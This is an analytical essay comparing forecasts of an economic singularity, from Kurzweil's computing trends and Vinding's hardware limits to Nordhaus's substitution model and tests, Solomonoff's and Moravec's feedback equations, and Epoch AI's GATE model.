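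The hardware of 2023 was roughly five years behind Kurzweil's forecast, a fairly small error for a forecast made 22 years ahead. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600, could perform roughly 660 trillion low-precision operations a second of the kind that neural networks use. That is 4 × 10^14 per $1,000, about a fiftieth of Kurzweil's figure, and his formula gives that level for around 2018. The comparison is rough, since it ignores the rest of the computer and treats different kinds of calculation as equal.

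There is less evidence for the predicted acceleration. A former chip designer, commenting on the 2023 post, calculated that the hundredfold gain in price-performance ending in 2003 took six years, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. The post fits a curve like Kurzweil's to data since 1900 and treats such slowdowns as the late stage of one technology before another replaces it. Its curve implies a gain of about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030, compared with tenfold for an ordinary exponential. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, the gain over those seven years would be about 16-fold.

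A timeline for computing progress also can't be used to forecast output until someone specifies how computing affects output. In the early 2000s the link looked strong. A post on Econlib (2003) credited Kurzweil with anticipating the recent pickup in American growth better than economists had. In *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) then turned Kurzweil's ideas into a testable forecast. If the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too, from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next and 14% in the one after. Output per worker would then be more than seven times as high in 2025 as in 2005.

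The predicted growth did not happen. According to figures in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a review of the forecast by the think tank FAI, real output per person in the United States rose by no more than about 60% over those twenty years. Kurzweil had said in 2001 that the economy would soon be capable of growing by more than 3.5% a year. FAI finds that growth exceeded that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one during the housing boom and one during the recovery from the pandemic.

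Kurzweil's explanation, in a 2024 book, is that economic statistics miss most of the value of information technology. The university computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a far more powerful smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. This explanation has some merit, and it weakens the claim that gross world product already includes everything computing contributes. But it doesn't justify using computing progress to predict when an economic singularity will occur because, as FAI argues, gains that never appear in measured output cannot make measured output explode.

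Defenders of output-only forecasts can also borrow a reply from Kurzweil. He prefers the trend in computing to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because any single technology eventually reaches its limits. Computing had already moved through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reached the integrated circuit. By the same reasoning, output should be even safer to extrapolate, since it averages over computing and every other technology. The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil's argument requires the cost of computing to keep falling at the same rate after chips stop shrinking, but gives no reason why the replacement technologies should keep that pace.

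Output is a broad average, so it protects a forecaster against the failure of one technology, but not against a change that affects them all, as the fall in birth rates did. It is also slow to reflect a new technology that is still a small part of the economy. Output is therefore the safer guide while the causes of growth stay the same, but in the AI story those causes change.

### Vinding's case that hardware makes an explosion less likely

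Kurzweil expects computing to bring the singularity closer. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, draws the opposite conclusion from hardware. Economists agree that information technology drove much of recent growth, but Moore's law was nearing its end, and nobody could be sure that another kind of hardware would take over. Better software would not necessarily compensate, since software seemed to improve largely because hardware did.

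The main evidence comes from the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The performance of the slowest machine on the list grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010 and more slowly after that. The performance of the fastest machine and the combined total also grew exponentially, until their growth slowed around 2013. By 2021, all 500 together had less computing power than the fastest one alone would have had if the old trend had continued.

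Vinding adds that many other machines are close to their physical limits. Electric motors already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, so nobody can make them ten times as efficient. A reader called such examples cherry-picked, noting that crushing rock is only about 1% efficient and that a typical field turns about 0.1% of sunlight into food. Still, if some of the things an economy depends on have little room to improve, they limit how fast it can grow.

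On this view, Roodman's model is too optimistic because it leaves out these limits. Vinding also notes that the model has fit poorly since 1980, and elsewhere measures the slowdown in doublings of the world economy instead of years. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, while its growth rate has fallen from more than 5% to around 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth.

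Some parts of the hardware argument have held up better than others. In 2021 the obvious counterexample was the rapid growth in the computation used to train the largest AI systems. Vinding replied that this growth appeared to have stopped after 2018 and had in any case been unsustainable, citing losses at the AI company DeepMind of $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018. Those losses are tiny compared with the $720–740 billion that four technology companies expect to invest in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and that one of Meta's will have more than twice as much by January 2028.

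The argument about price-performance has held up better than the one about spending. Hundredfold gains do take longer than they did in the 1990s, but slower progress doesn't mean that a limit is near. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, and practical machines may need a hundred times that. Another reply to Vinding estimated that conventional computing could still become about 100,000 times more efficient. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that would take more than forty years, though today's transistor designs may reach their limits much sooner.

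### Does a growth explosion need a hardware explosion?

Vinding put this question to Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, in the comments on Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*. The post argues that an AI-driven explosion this century is plausible enough that current economic trends should not count heavily against it. Karnofsky conceded that, based on those trends alone, he would have put the chance of an explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. Analysis of AI itself raised his estimate to somewhat above 50%. He added that the growth models he relied on already allowed for ideas getting harder to find.

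Another commenter answered more directly, arguing that an AI-driven explosion would need far more hardware but not necessarily better hardware. People and machines could build more chip factories and open more mines, while better software got more work out of each chip. It would then matter little that individual chips were close to their limits.

Vinding replied that without large gains in efficiency, a sudden increase in the scale of production was even less likely. Energy use has grown roughly in step with the world economy, so an explosion in economic growth would probably need a similar explosion in power generation, which better software alone cannot provide. Vinding also cited industrial robots, whose numbers were growing by about 12% a year. If robots became the main workforce but each one contributed less and less to growth, the economy would grow by no more than 12% a year, well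 short of Nordhaus's threshold.

The commenter thought this used the wrong growth rate. How fast people adopt a technology while it is worse than the alternative is a poor guide to how fast they will adopt it once it is better. In 1975, a forecaster would have learned more about the future of personal computers from the falling cost of chips than from personal computer sales. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker, so robots that factories could build in days would remove one of the main limits on growth.

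Vinding answered that machines have been overtaking people at one task after another for decades while economic growth has slowed, and asked why the next tasks should be different. The commenter argued that future AI could take over far more tasks, much more quickly. However, he accepted that more hardware alone would produce faster growth but no explosion. An explosion would also require better software, and would last only until the possible software improvements ran out.

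The equation C = s × Y × P shows why they disagree so much about hardware. The share of output spent on computers cannot rise for ever. Once it levels off, purchases of computing still grow by about 36% a year if the economy grows by 3% a year and price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. If price-performance stalls, they grow by only 3%, the same rate as the economy. Hardware then cannot set off an explosion, though it could still expand quickly if software started one. Vinding's argument is strong against a forecast that relies on ever cheaper chips, but much weaker against one that relies on software or on AI systems building their own factories.

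### How much of the charge stands

Such forecasts are rarely inconsistent in the strict sense. To be so, a forecast would have to predict infinite output and also assume a limit on hardware that holds however rich the world becomes, and Roodman does not expect infinite output. Incompleteness is a more serious problem. Anyone who expects AI to cause the explosion and also dates it to 2047 needs a separate reason to think AI will be ready by then. Roodman offers 2047 only as an outside view, so this criticism applies more to people who quote the date as a forecast about AI.

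The dispute between Kurzweil and Vinding is about evidence. Both take hardware into account, but they disagree about how long it will keep improving and how that will affect the economy. Adding a variable for computing to a growth model does not settle the dispute either. Nordhaus (2015) includes one in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* and still concludes that the singularity "is not near", because the effect of cheap computing depends on how well it can replace the other inputs to production.

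## The case that computing matters only if it can replace other inputs

Nordhaus argued that a trend in computing, however fast, implies nothing about economic growth until one knows what computers can replace. Hanson had made a similar argument earlier, shortly before he turned to growth modes, but Nordhaus built the idea into a model and proposed tests for it.

### Hanson's worst investment

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) considered whether the economy might soon grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled about every two years for half a century. Over the previous few centuries, population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35, so total consumption had doubled roughly every 23. At those rates, over fifty years computing power would grow by a factor of more than 30 million and total consumption by a factor of a little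 over four.

Hanson argues that the gap exists because production needs many inputs at once, including land, materials, energy, skilled people, specialized machines and official permits. When one of them becomes much cheaper, the others hold output back. Hardware prices fell quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the business that wanted to use them did not fall nearly as fast. Free electricity generation would also change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Time is a bottleneck too, since people take years to reorganize their work around a new machine. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such limiting tasks weak links.

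Competition among investors is another reason why a brilliant technology may do little for growth. Investors fund projects from best to worst until the next one would pay too little to be worth it, and the return on the last one funded sets the market rate. Hanson argues that investors compete away the extra return on the best projects by racing to be first, so even these projects may not raise growth. For example, Microsoft's operating system gave it many lucrative opportunities, but the prospect of those profits had made everyone try harder in the earlier race to become the standard. In general, somebody starts a project as soon as it will pay a competitive return, even if it would have paid far more had everyone waited.

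A technology that improves a moderate number of good projects may therefore leave growth unchanged. To set off explosive growth, it must greatly raise the return on the worst investment anyone makes, and for that it has to improve nearly every kind of capital. Hanson's equation for the return that investors demand shows how demanding this is:

r = p + g

Here p, about 3% a year, is the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the growth of consumption per person. People who expect to be richer later need a bigger reward for saving now. In 1995 consumption per person was growing by 2% a year, which gives a return of 5%. If consumption per person grew by 20% a year, even the least profitable project that anyone funded would have to return 23%.

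The same model also gives a date. Let n be population growth, and let x be the fraction of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, divided by the share of the returns that investors keep for themselves. Then

total growth = (p − n) × x/(1 − x)

With the 1995 values of n (1.4%) and x (68%), the formula gives growth of 3.4% a year. Growth passes 20% when x reaches 93%, and it approaches infinity as x approaches 100%. Hanson infers that x was about 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905, so it had been rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If x kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% around 2150.

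In a comment published with the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this line rests on three data points, not counting a figure for 1750 that Hanson called very crude. Hanson accepted that the extrapolation was "especially problematic" and did not expect better data to fall on a straight line. The extrapolation is also another forecast that omits computing.

The condition on the worst investment has held up better than the date. Bostrom suggested that superintelligence combined with nanotechnology would be broad enough to meet it. Hanson agreed that both might be very widely useful, but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to more advanced ones. A faster spreadsheet clearly fails the condition. An AI system that could train staff, design machines and organize a building site would come much closer to meeting it, because it would ease the bottlenecks.

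### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus reduces the economy to two inputs. One is information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. He calls the other labour, though it stands for everything else. Output is

Y = F(AK, L)

where K is the amount of information capital, A is how productive each unit of it is, and L is labour. All technological progress takes the form of better information capital, so A grows at a constant rate h while labour grows at a slower rate n. People invest a fixed fraction s of output, and capital wears out at a rate δ:

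dK/dt = sY − δK

Writing g( ) for a growth rate, output then grows at

g(Y) = α × (h + g(K)) + (1 − α) × n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective information capital, AK, rises by 1%. In competitive markets it also equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of this capital. As computing becomes abundant relative to labour, α can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the elasticity of substitution.

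If the elasticity is below 1, the value of each unit of computing falls faster than its use grows. The share of income going to owners of information capital shrinks, and α tends to zero. Output eventually grows at n, no faster than labour, so output per person stops growing. Nordhaus concludes that in this case rapid progress in information technology will "eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

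If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). With a constant workforce, progress of 10% a year and an α of one third, growth settles at 5% a year.

If the elasticity is above 1, businesses switch to computing so readily that α climbs towards 1. Labour then hardly limits output, and the production function approaches a straight line, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. If A starts at 1, each unit of capital produces

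Y/K = ce^(ht)

Dividing the investment equation by K shows that capital grows at sY/K − δ. Since output is proportional to A times K, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

g(Y) = h + sce^(ht) − δ

The middle term makes growth accelerate. Suppose people invest 20% of output and each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Investment then adds 10% to the capital stock each year. Seven years later, with h at 10%, each unit of capital produces about twice as much, so the same saving rate adds 20% a year, and after another seven years it adds 40%. The growth rate eventually passes any given number, even though computing improves at the same steady rate throughout.

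The "surprise" Nordhaus points out is that the economy can speed up even if computing doesn't. It is enough that information capital can replace other inputs and that people can use its output to make more information capital.

Nordhaus's equation for capital has the same form as Kurzweil's equation for computing knowledge, and both give a double exponential, which is finite on every date. Nordhaus uses "unbounded growth" to mean that the growth rate has no upper limit. His model can therefore reach an economic singularity but not a mathematical one, such as the infinity at the end of Roodman's curve.

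### How long an elastic economy takes to explode

Nordhaus ran the model with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were rising by 200% a year. Output growth passed 20% a year at about the time the capital share passed 80%.

The long delay follows from how slowly the capital share responds when the elasticity is only a little above 1. For the production function with a constant elasticity,

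α/(1 − α) = a constant × (AK/L)^ρ, where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose information capital starts with one third of income, so its owners get half as much as everyone else. For its share to reach 80%, they must get four times as much as everyone else, so the ratio has to rise eightfold. With an elasticity of 1.25, ρ is 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to rise by a factor of 8^5, or about 33,000.

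| Elasticity | Rise in effective capital per worker needed | Years at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6 billion-fold | 240 |
| 1.25 | 33,000-fold | 109 |
| 1.5 | 512-fold | 65 |
| 2 | 64-fold | 44 |

The last column counts only improvements in technology, but people also accumulate machines, which helps explain why Nordhaus's run took about 70 years instead of 109. The date is still extremely sensitive to a number that economists can barely measure.

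Wages soar in this model even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, because each worker uses a rapidly growing amount of capital. This result depends on treating all workers as one group that computers can replace only imperfectly. If information capital could completely replace one group of workers, that group's pay would fall along with the price of computers. Nordhaus gives the example of "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and who earned a premium in the 19th century until mechanical calculators arrived.

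### Why demand alone cannot do it

Cheap computing could also raise growth by changing what people buy. Nordhaus considers an economy in which households buy information and handicrafts, both made with the same basic input, which grows at its own pace. Suppose productivity improves by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Leaving aside growth in the basic input, consumption then grows at the average of 10% and zero, weighted by the share of spending on each.

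If demand is elastic, spending shifts towards information and the average rises towards 10%. It can't go higher because people consume information in this economy, and producing more of it doesn't increase the supply of the basic input. In the production model, by contrast, computers help to make more computers, which lets the growth rate keep rising.

The shift in spending is also slow. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of information spending to handicraft spending rises by about 2.5% a year. At that rate, computers' share of spending would grow from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. This shift would have added 0.06 percentage points to consumption growth. At the same pace, computers would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

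The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), had reached a similar conclusion from the demand side. *The singularity and the knife-edge* distinguished two futures for Moore's law. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would fade away. Or digital methods might keep replacing others, as they had in photography and music, and each converted industry would start to improve at the speed of computing. Quiggin put technical progress in communications at 4–5% a year before about 1990 and 70% a year afterwards.

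The outcome depends on whether the elasticity of demand for computation is below or above 1. Growth stays near its usual 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He suggests the elasticity might stay there if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement in accuracy takes a multiple of the previous computing power.

Quiggin's 70% figure also shows that the demand-side limit on growth depends on how fast the leading sector improves. In Nordhaus's example, growth can't exceed 10%, which is below his 20% threshold for an economic singularity. If people came to spend nearly all their money on goods that improved as fast as computer chips, growth could cross that threshold before leveling off.

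Spending shows little sign of such a shift. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods on their own show no consistent pattern. Internet access and photographic equipment both became cheaper between 1990 and 2012, but internet access took a rapidly growing share of spending while photographic equipment lost share.

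### The six tests

If the elastic case holds, signs of an approaching singularity should appear in economic statistics long before growth reaches 20%. Nordhaus looked for six such signs in US data in the 2017 revision of his paper.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates lie on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
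| Rising productivity growth | Peak in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Overall ratio slowly falling | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Up since 1960, but still small | Weakly positive |
| Hidden progress that shows up outside the computer industry | No general speed-up between 1987 and 2014 | Negative |

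Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that the use of more labour and capital doesn't explain.

Nordhaus extends the capital share's trend since 2000 until the share reaches 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation. In the text, he dates this to 2100, give or take 20 years, but his summary table gives 100 years, give or take 20. He also projects the share of information capital forward at its 1960 to 2012 growth rate and finds that it would take more than a century to reach 80%. Over that period, software, research and other intellectual property grew from 2.8% of private capital to 6.4%, while computers slipped from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5%.

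The sixth test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers do. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, they will undercount its inputs, and its productivity will seem to rise without explanation. Widespread undercounting should therefore appear as faster productivity growth in industries that use computers. Productivity in air transport did grow by 2.7% a year, but most industries showed nothing similar. In the computer and electronics industry itself, productivity growth fell from 11% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

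Undercounting can still hide gains in what consumers buy directly. Nordhaus puts consumer purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of national output and assumes, as an upper limit, that statisticians miss 10 percentage points of productivity growth a year in these goods. He calculates the effect on the whole economy as 0.025 percentage points, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points. That would be a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–14, but it is far below a threshold of 20%.

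Nordhaus's 2015 working paper also looked for falling prices of capital goods and faster wage growth, but the 2017 revision replaced these with the tests of elasticity and mismeasurement. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), kept the 2017 list, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. Nordhaus worded the journal version slightly more cautiously, calling it a "tentative conclusion" that the singularity is not near and presenting the tests as a source of early warning.

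The evidence behind the 2021 version was older than its publication date suggests. Of the data files Nordhaus deposited with the article, the productivity file dates from 2019, but the capital stock file dates from June 2014. The simulation file has the same name as the one he cited in 2017. The published conclusion therefore does not cover the surge of investment in AI chips, most of which came later.

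### What the tests can and cannot settle

The elasticity of substitution matters most, and the evidence on it is weakest. Nordhaus cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for a large set of countries. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technology has favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. In his model, 1.08 implies that growth will eventually explode, while 0.66 implies that computing will eventually stop mattering. He writes that the data provide little, if any, evidence on this parameter.

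Those estimates cover all capital. For information equipment alone, Nordhaus calculates an elasticity of 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 since 2000. The elasticity for intellectual property products, which include software and research, is above 1 in both periods. He derives these figures from how the make-up of the capital stock changed as prices fell, so they mainly show whether businesses bought computers instead of other equipment, whereas a singularity depends on whether computers can replace people.

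The elasticity might also change. Nordhaus sees no reason why it should be constant, and he gives an example of how abruptly it could shift. Going from two pilots in an aeroplane to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit. We could learn little about that last step from decades of data on machines that help pilots. He accepts that most past inventions multiplied human work, and that machines able to automate further tasks by themselves would be different. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks that if Simon was right about computers, he was probably wrong about productivity.

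The test of the capital share also doesn't match the model. Capital in the model means information capital, but the share Nordhaus tracks includes income from housing, mineral royalties and small businesses. He notes that some analysts attribute much of the share's recent rise to housing or measurement errors. The share of information capital alone must be far smaller. If that share is 5% and the elasticity is 1.25, effective information capital per worker would have to grow about 2.5 billion-fold before the share reached 80%. That would take nearly 230 years at 10% a year, but under 80 years at 32% a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds AI chips have been improving since the early 2010s.

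Projecting the capital share in a straight line gives much the same forecast as the S-curve it follows in the model, where it can't exceed 100%. If α/(1 − α) kept rising at its recent pace, the share would go from about 40% in 2015 to 80% in roughly 90 years, close to the straight-line result. The more serious problems are that the trend covers only fifteen years and that, in the model, the pace picks up as capital accumulates faster. The share could therefore rise slowly in the early decades of a singularity, just as it could if no singularity were coming.

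Capital may even fall relative to output in a singularity, although the test is for a rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves this test out of its tracker because, it argues, each unit of capital would eventually produce ever more output, lowering the ratio. Nordhaus's equations support this, since the ratio of physical capital to output falls at the rate h once Y = cAK. Even if statisticians adjust capital for quality, as they did in the data he used, the ratio rises only for a time and then levels off at 1/c. The lab kept three of the six indicators, and in July 2026 it rated the capital share as strong evidence of transformation but productivity growth as neutral.

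A broader objection is that Nordhaus sets h, the rate of progress in computing, from outside the model, so nothing in the economy can change it. In his model, richer societies don't do more chip research, and AI systems don't help design their successors. He discusses theories in which output feeds back into technology but puts them aside, because productivity growth had not accelerated and because they assume that research doesn't run into diminishing returns. But in Roodman's illustrative economy, growth can explode even if ideas become much harder to find.

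Adding that feedback would bring the date forward in the elastic case. In the inelastic case, faster progress in computing would change nothing within the model, because scarce other inputs would still limit output. But this holds only if progress improves information capital and nothing else. If cheap computing also led to better seeds, batteries and building methods, the other inputs would become more productive too, and growth could continue even with an elasticity below 1. Nordhaus's framework largely omits this role of computing as a source of ideas and treats it as a substitute for work.

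Physical limits are a reason to doubt the elastic case. Nordhaus answers that better technology can reduce the need for resources as fast as output grows, and points out that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. But electric motors, Vinding's example, are already about 90% efficient, so they cannot improve nearly as much. If production still needs motors, the fall in computing's energy use is weak evidence that computing can replace them.

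### Nordhaus and Roodman compared

Roodman's model gives a median explosion year of 2047, while the two positive tests in Nordhaus's paper put growth of 20% a year about a century away. One participant in an online discussion of the paper weighed both forecasts and estimated, from this kind of broad economic evidence, that the chance of a singularity by 2100 is probably under 50%. He added that even a singularity a hundred years away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

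The participant expected a later date than Roodman mainly for two reasons that did not come from Nordhaus. The first was that periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, so an economy that has stagnated for about forty years is likely to stagnate for a while longer. Roodman leaves this out for simplicity, and the participant guessed that including it would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, which would move Roodman's median to between 2067 and 2087. The second was that population growth may have caused much of the past acceleration, in which case falling birth rates have ended it, as in Kremer's fuller model.

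Another participant argued that each model is more detailed in some respects. Roodman's includes random shocks but makes few assumptions about how production works, while Nordhaus's has no shocks but divides production into inputs and specifies how they combine. Both participants rejected the idea that Nordhaus's method is inherently more trustworthy. The first participant pointed out that it combines a little recent data with strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. He also doubted that information capital could take over almost completely while physical capital kept growing slowly.

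These criticisms seem fair, but they don't refute Nordhaus's conditional claim. Forecasters can't use computing progress to date an explosion without an estimate of what computers can replace, and the available estimates are too imprecise for that. Forecasters who watched only output wouldn't learn early on what computers can replace, either. In Nordhaus's example of consumer spending, a decade of elastic demand for computers added only 0.06 percentage points to growth, which is too little for them to notice.

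## The case for building computing into the model

In Nordhaus's model, computing improves at the same steady rate whatever happens in the economy. But people design chips and write software, and if AI systems can do that work, each improvement in computing will speed up the next. Researchers have modeled this feedback loop since 1985. Unlike models that track only output, theirs describe how a growth explosion would start, but they need several numbers that nobody has measured well.

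### Doubling times that shrink

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, thanks to a few thousand scientists and engineers. If AI systems did as much research as those people, the research community would effectively double, and the next halving would take two years instead of four.

In Ord's simplified version of the argument, AI systems take over the work of doubling computing speed, and their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

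Solomonoff's own equations are less abrupt because somebody has to buy the machines. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, with R = 1 meaning enough to match the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = A × c

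where A is 0.173, the value that makes x double every four years when c is 1. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = R + (A/2) × (c² − 1)

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and the community grows hyperbolically with an exponent of 2. It becomes infinite after roughly 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

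Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point corresponds to an R of 0.1. He did not believe in the infinity, but he thought the research community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The equations give the timing of the explosion only relative to the moment when machines can do the research. Solomonoff thought this required a general theory of problem solving, which he expected would take 1 to 50 years to develop. The starting date was therefore much more uncertain than the length of the explosion. R is also constant, so the economy's only role is to supply a fixed amount of money.

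In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much the result depends on computing improving exponentially. He assumes that V = e^W, where V is computer speed and W is the world's knowledge. If people add to knowledge at a constant pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed. With the starting speed and the constant of proportionality both set to 1, dW/dt = e^W and the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

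Moravec then found that much weaker returns would be enough for a singularity. Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and the first takes a year. If the second generation works twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... years. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If speed rises with the square of the generation number, the generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 ... years, which add up to about 1.64 years, so there is a singularity. Ord reports that Moravec eventually located the threshold only slightly above the first case, where the speed of generation n rises as n × log n × log(log n) × ...

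### Hanson's challenge to Yudkowsky

The series of shrinking doublings also appeared in an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected computers to match human brains around 2035. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing list post, called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but disputed its assumption that hardware improves in proportion to the amount of thinking behind it. If all human thinking counts, computing should have been speeding up for as long as the population had been growing, yet for most of that time it had not improved at all. If only hardware research counts, the doubling time should have followed the number of hardware researchers over the previous fifty years, and Hanson did not think it had.

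Damien Sullivan (1998), another member of the list, objected to Yudkowsky's description of past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". He argued that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. If so, the steady pace of Moore's law already included some help from computers, and that help had not caused an explosion.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied that the series only illustrated positive feedback. He did not find it plausible as a scenario, since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever. He still considered it a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that it might be far too optimistic in other respects, and that Yudkowsky therefore had to defend it before using it as a lower bound.

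I think Hanson was right about this. A scenario that leaves out some sources of growth is a minimum only if it doesn't overstate the ones it includes. The series assumes that twice the research effort always gives twice the progress, and that each doubling is no harder than the last. Later models replace both assumptions with numbers researchers can try to estimate.

### The research equation with AI researchers

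The standard equation for research comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In its application to AI, A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A shows its effect:

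growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises, so L has to keep growing for software to improve at a constant rate. This fits Hanson's observation that doubling times didn't shrink in proportion to the number of researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The number of AI researchers is the amount of computing hardware, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it:

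L = C × A

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If hardware stays the same, this is the familiar dY/dt = kY^r, with software efficiency in place of output and

r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and an explosion occurs only if the extra researchers more than offset the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas.

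Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.3, r is 1.3. A doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 through the larger workforce and by 0.81 through harder ideas, which raises it by about 23% overall. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8. Harder ideas then multiply the growth rate by 0.57, so a doubling lowers it by about 13% overall. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

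| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.3 (months) | r = 0.8 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| All later doublings together | 28 | no finite time |

In the first case, efficiency becomes infinite after a little over five years. In the second, it keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

Both cases are close to published estimates. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. The ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists central estimates of 1.89 for language models, about 1.2 for computer vision and 0.83 for computer chess. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and one for computer vision runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

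Holding hardware fixed isolates what software could do alone, but it makes the second case look slower than it would be in practice. If hardware grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software efficiency will eventually grow at a steady λ/(β − λ) times that rate. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the multiple is 3. Hardware growth of 10% a year would eventually bring software gains of about 33% a year. But the equation contains neither prices nor output, so it leaves out how the hardware is paid for.

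### GATE, from investment to output and back

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, is the most complete attempt to supply the missing economy. Its three modules form a loop, each feeding into the next.

The first module turns investment into effective compute. Society can spend money on computers, on research into better hardware or on research into better software. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation, with dollars in place of researchers. Effective compute, C, then changes as follows:

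dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − δC + I × H × S

S is software efficiency, H is the computation per dollar of hardware, and I is investment in new hardware. The growth rate of S multiplies all of C because better software improves every computer already running, while H appears only in the last term because better hardware improves only new purchases. The model uses a depreciation rate, δ, of about 30% a year.

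Several features slow this process down. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. The gains from research shrink as hardware and software approach their limits. The amount of heat the planet can safely get rid of also limits usable computing.

The second module turns effective compute into automation. Some of the computation trains AI systems, and the share of tasks they can do rises with the logarithm of the largest training run. If a millionfold increase separates the start of serious automation from its completion, each tenfold increase automates another sixth of the tasks. The rest runs the trained systems. The number of "digital workers" doing a task is the computation spent on it divided by the computation needed to match one worker's output. Within limits, developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting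 the system compute for longer on each problem.

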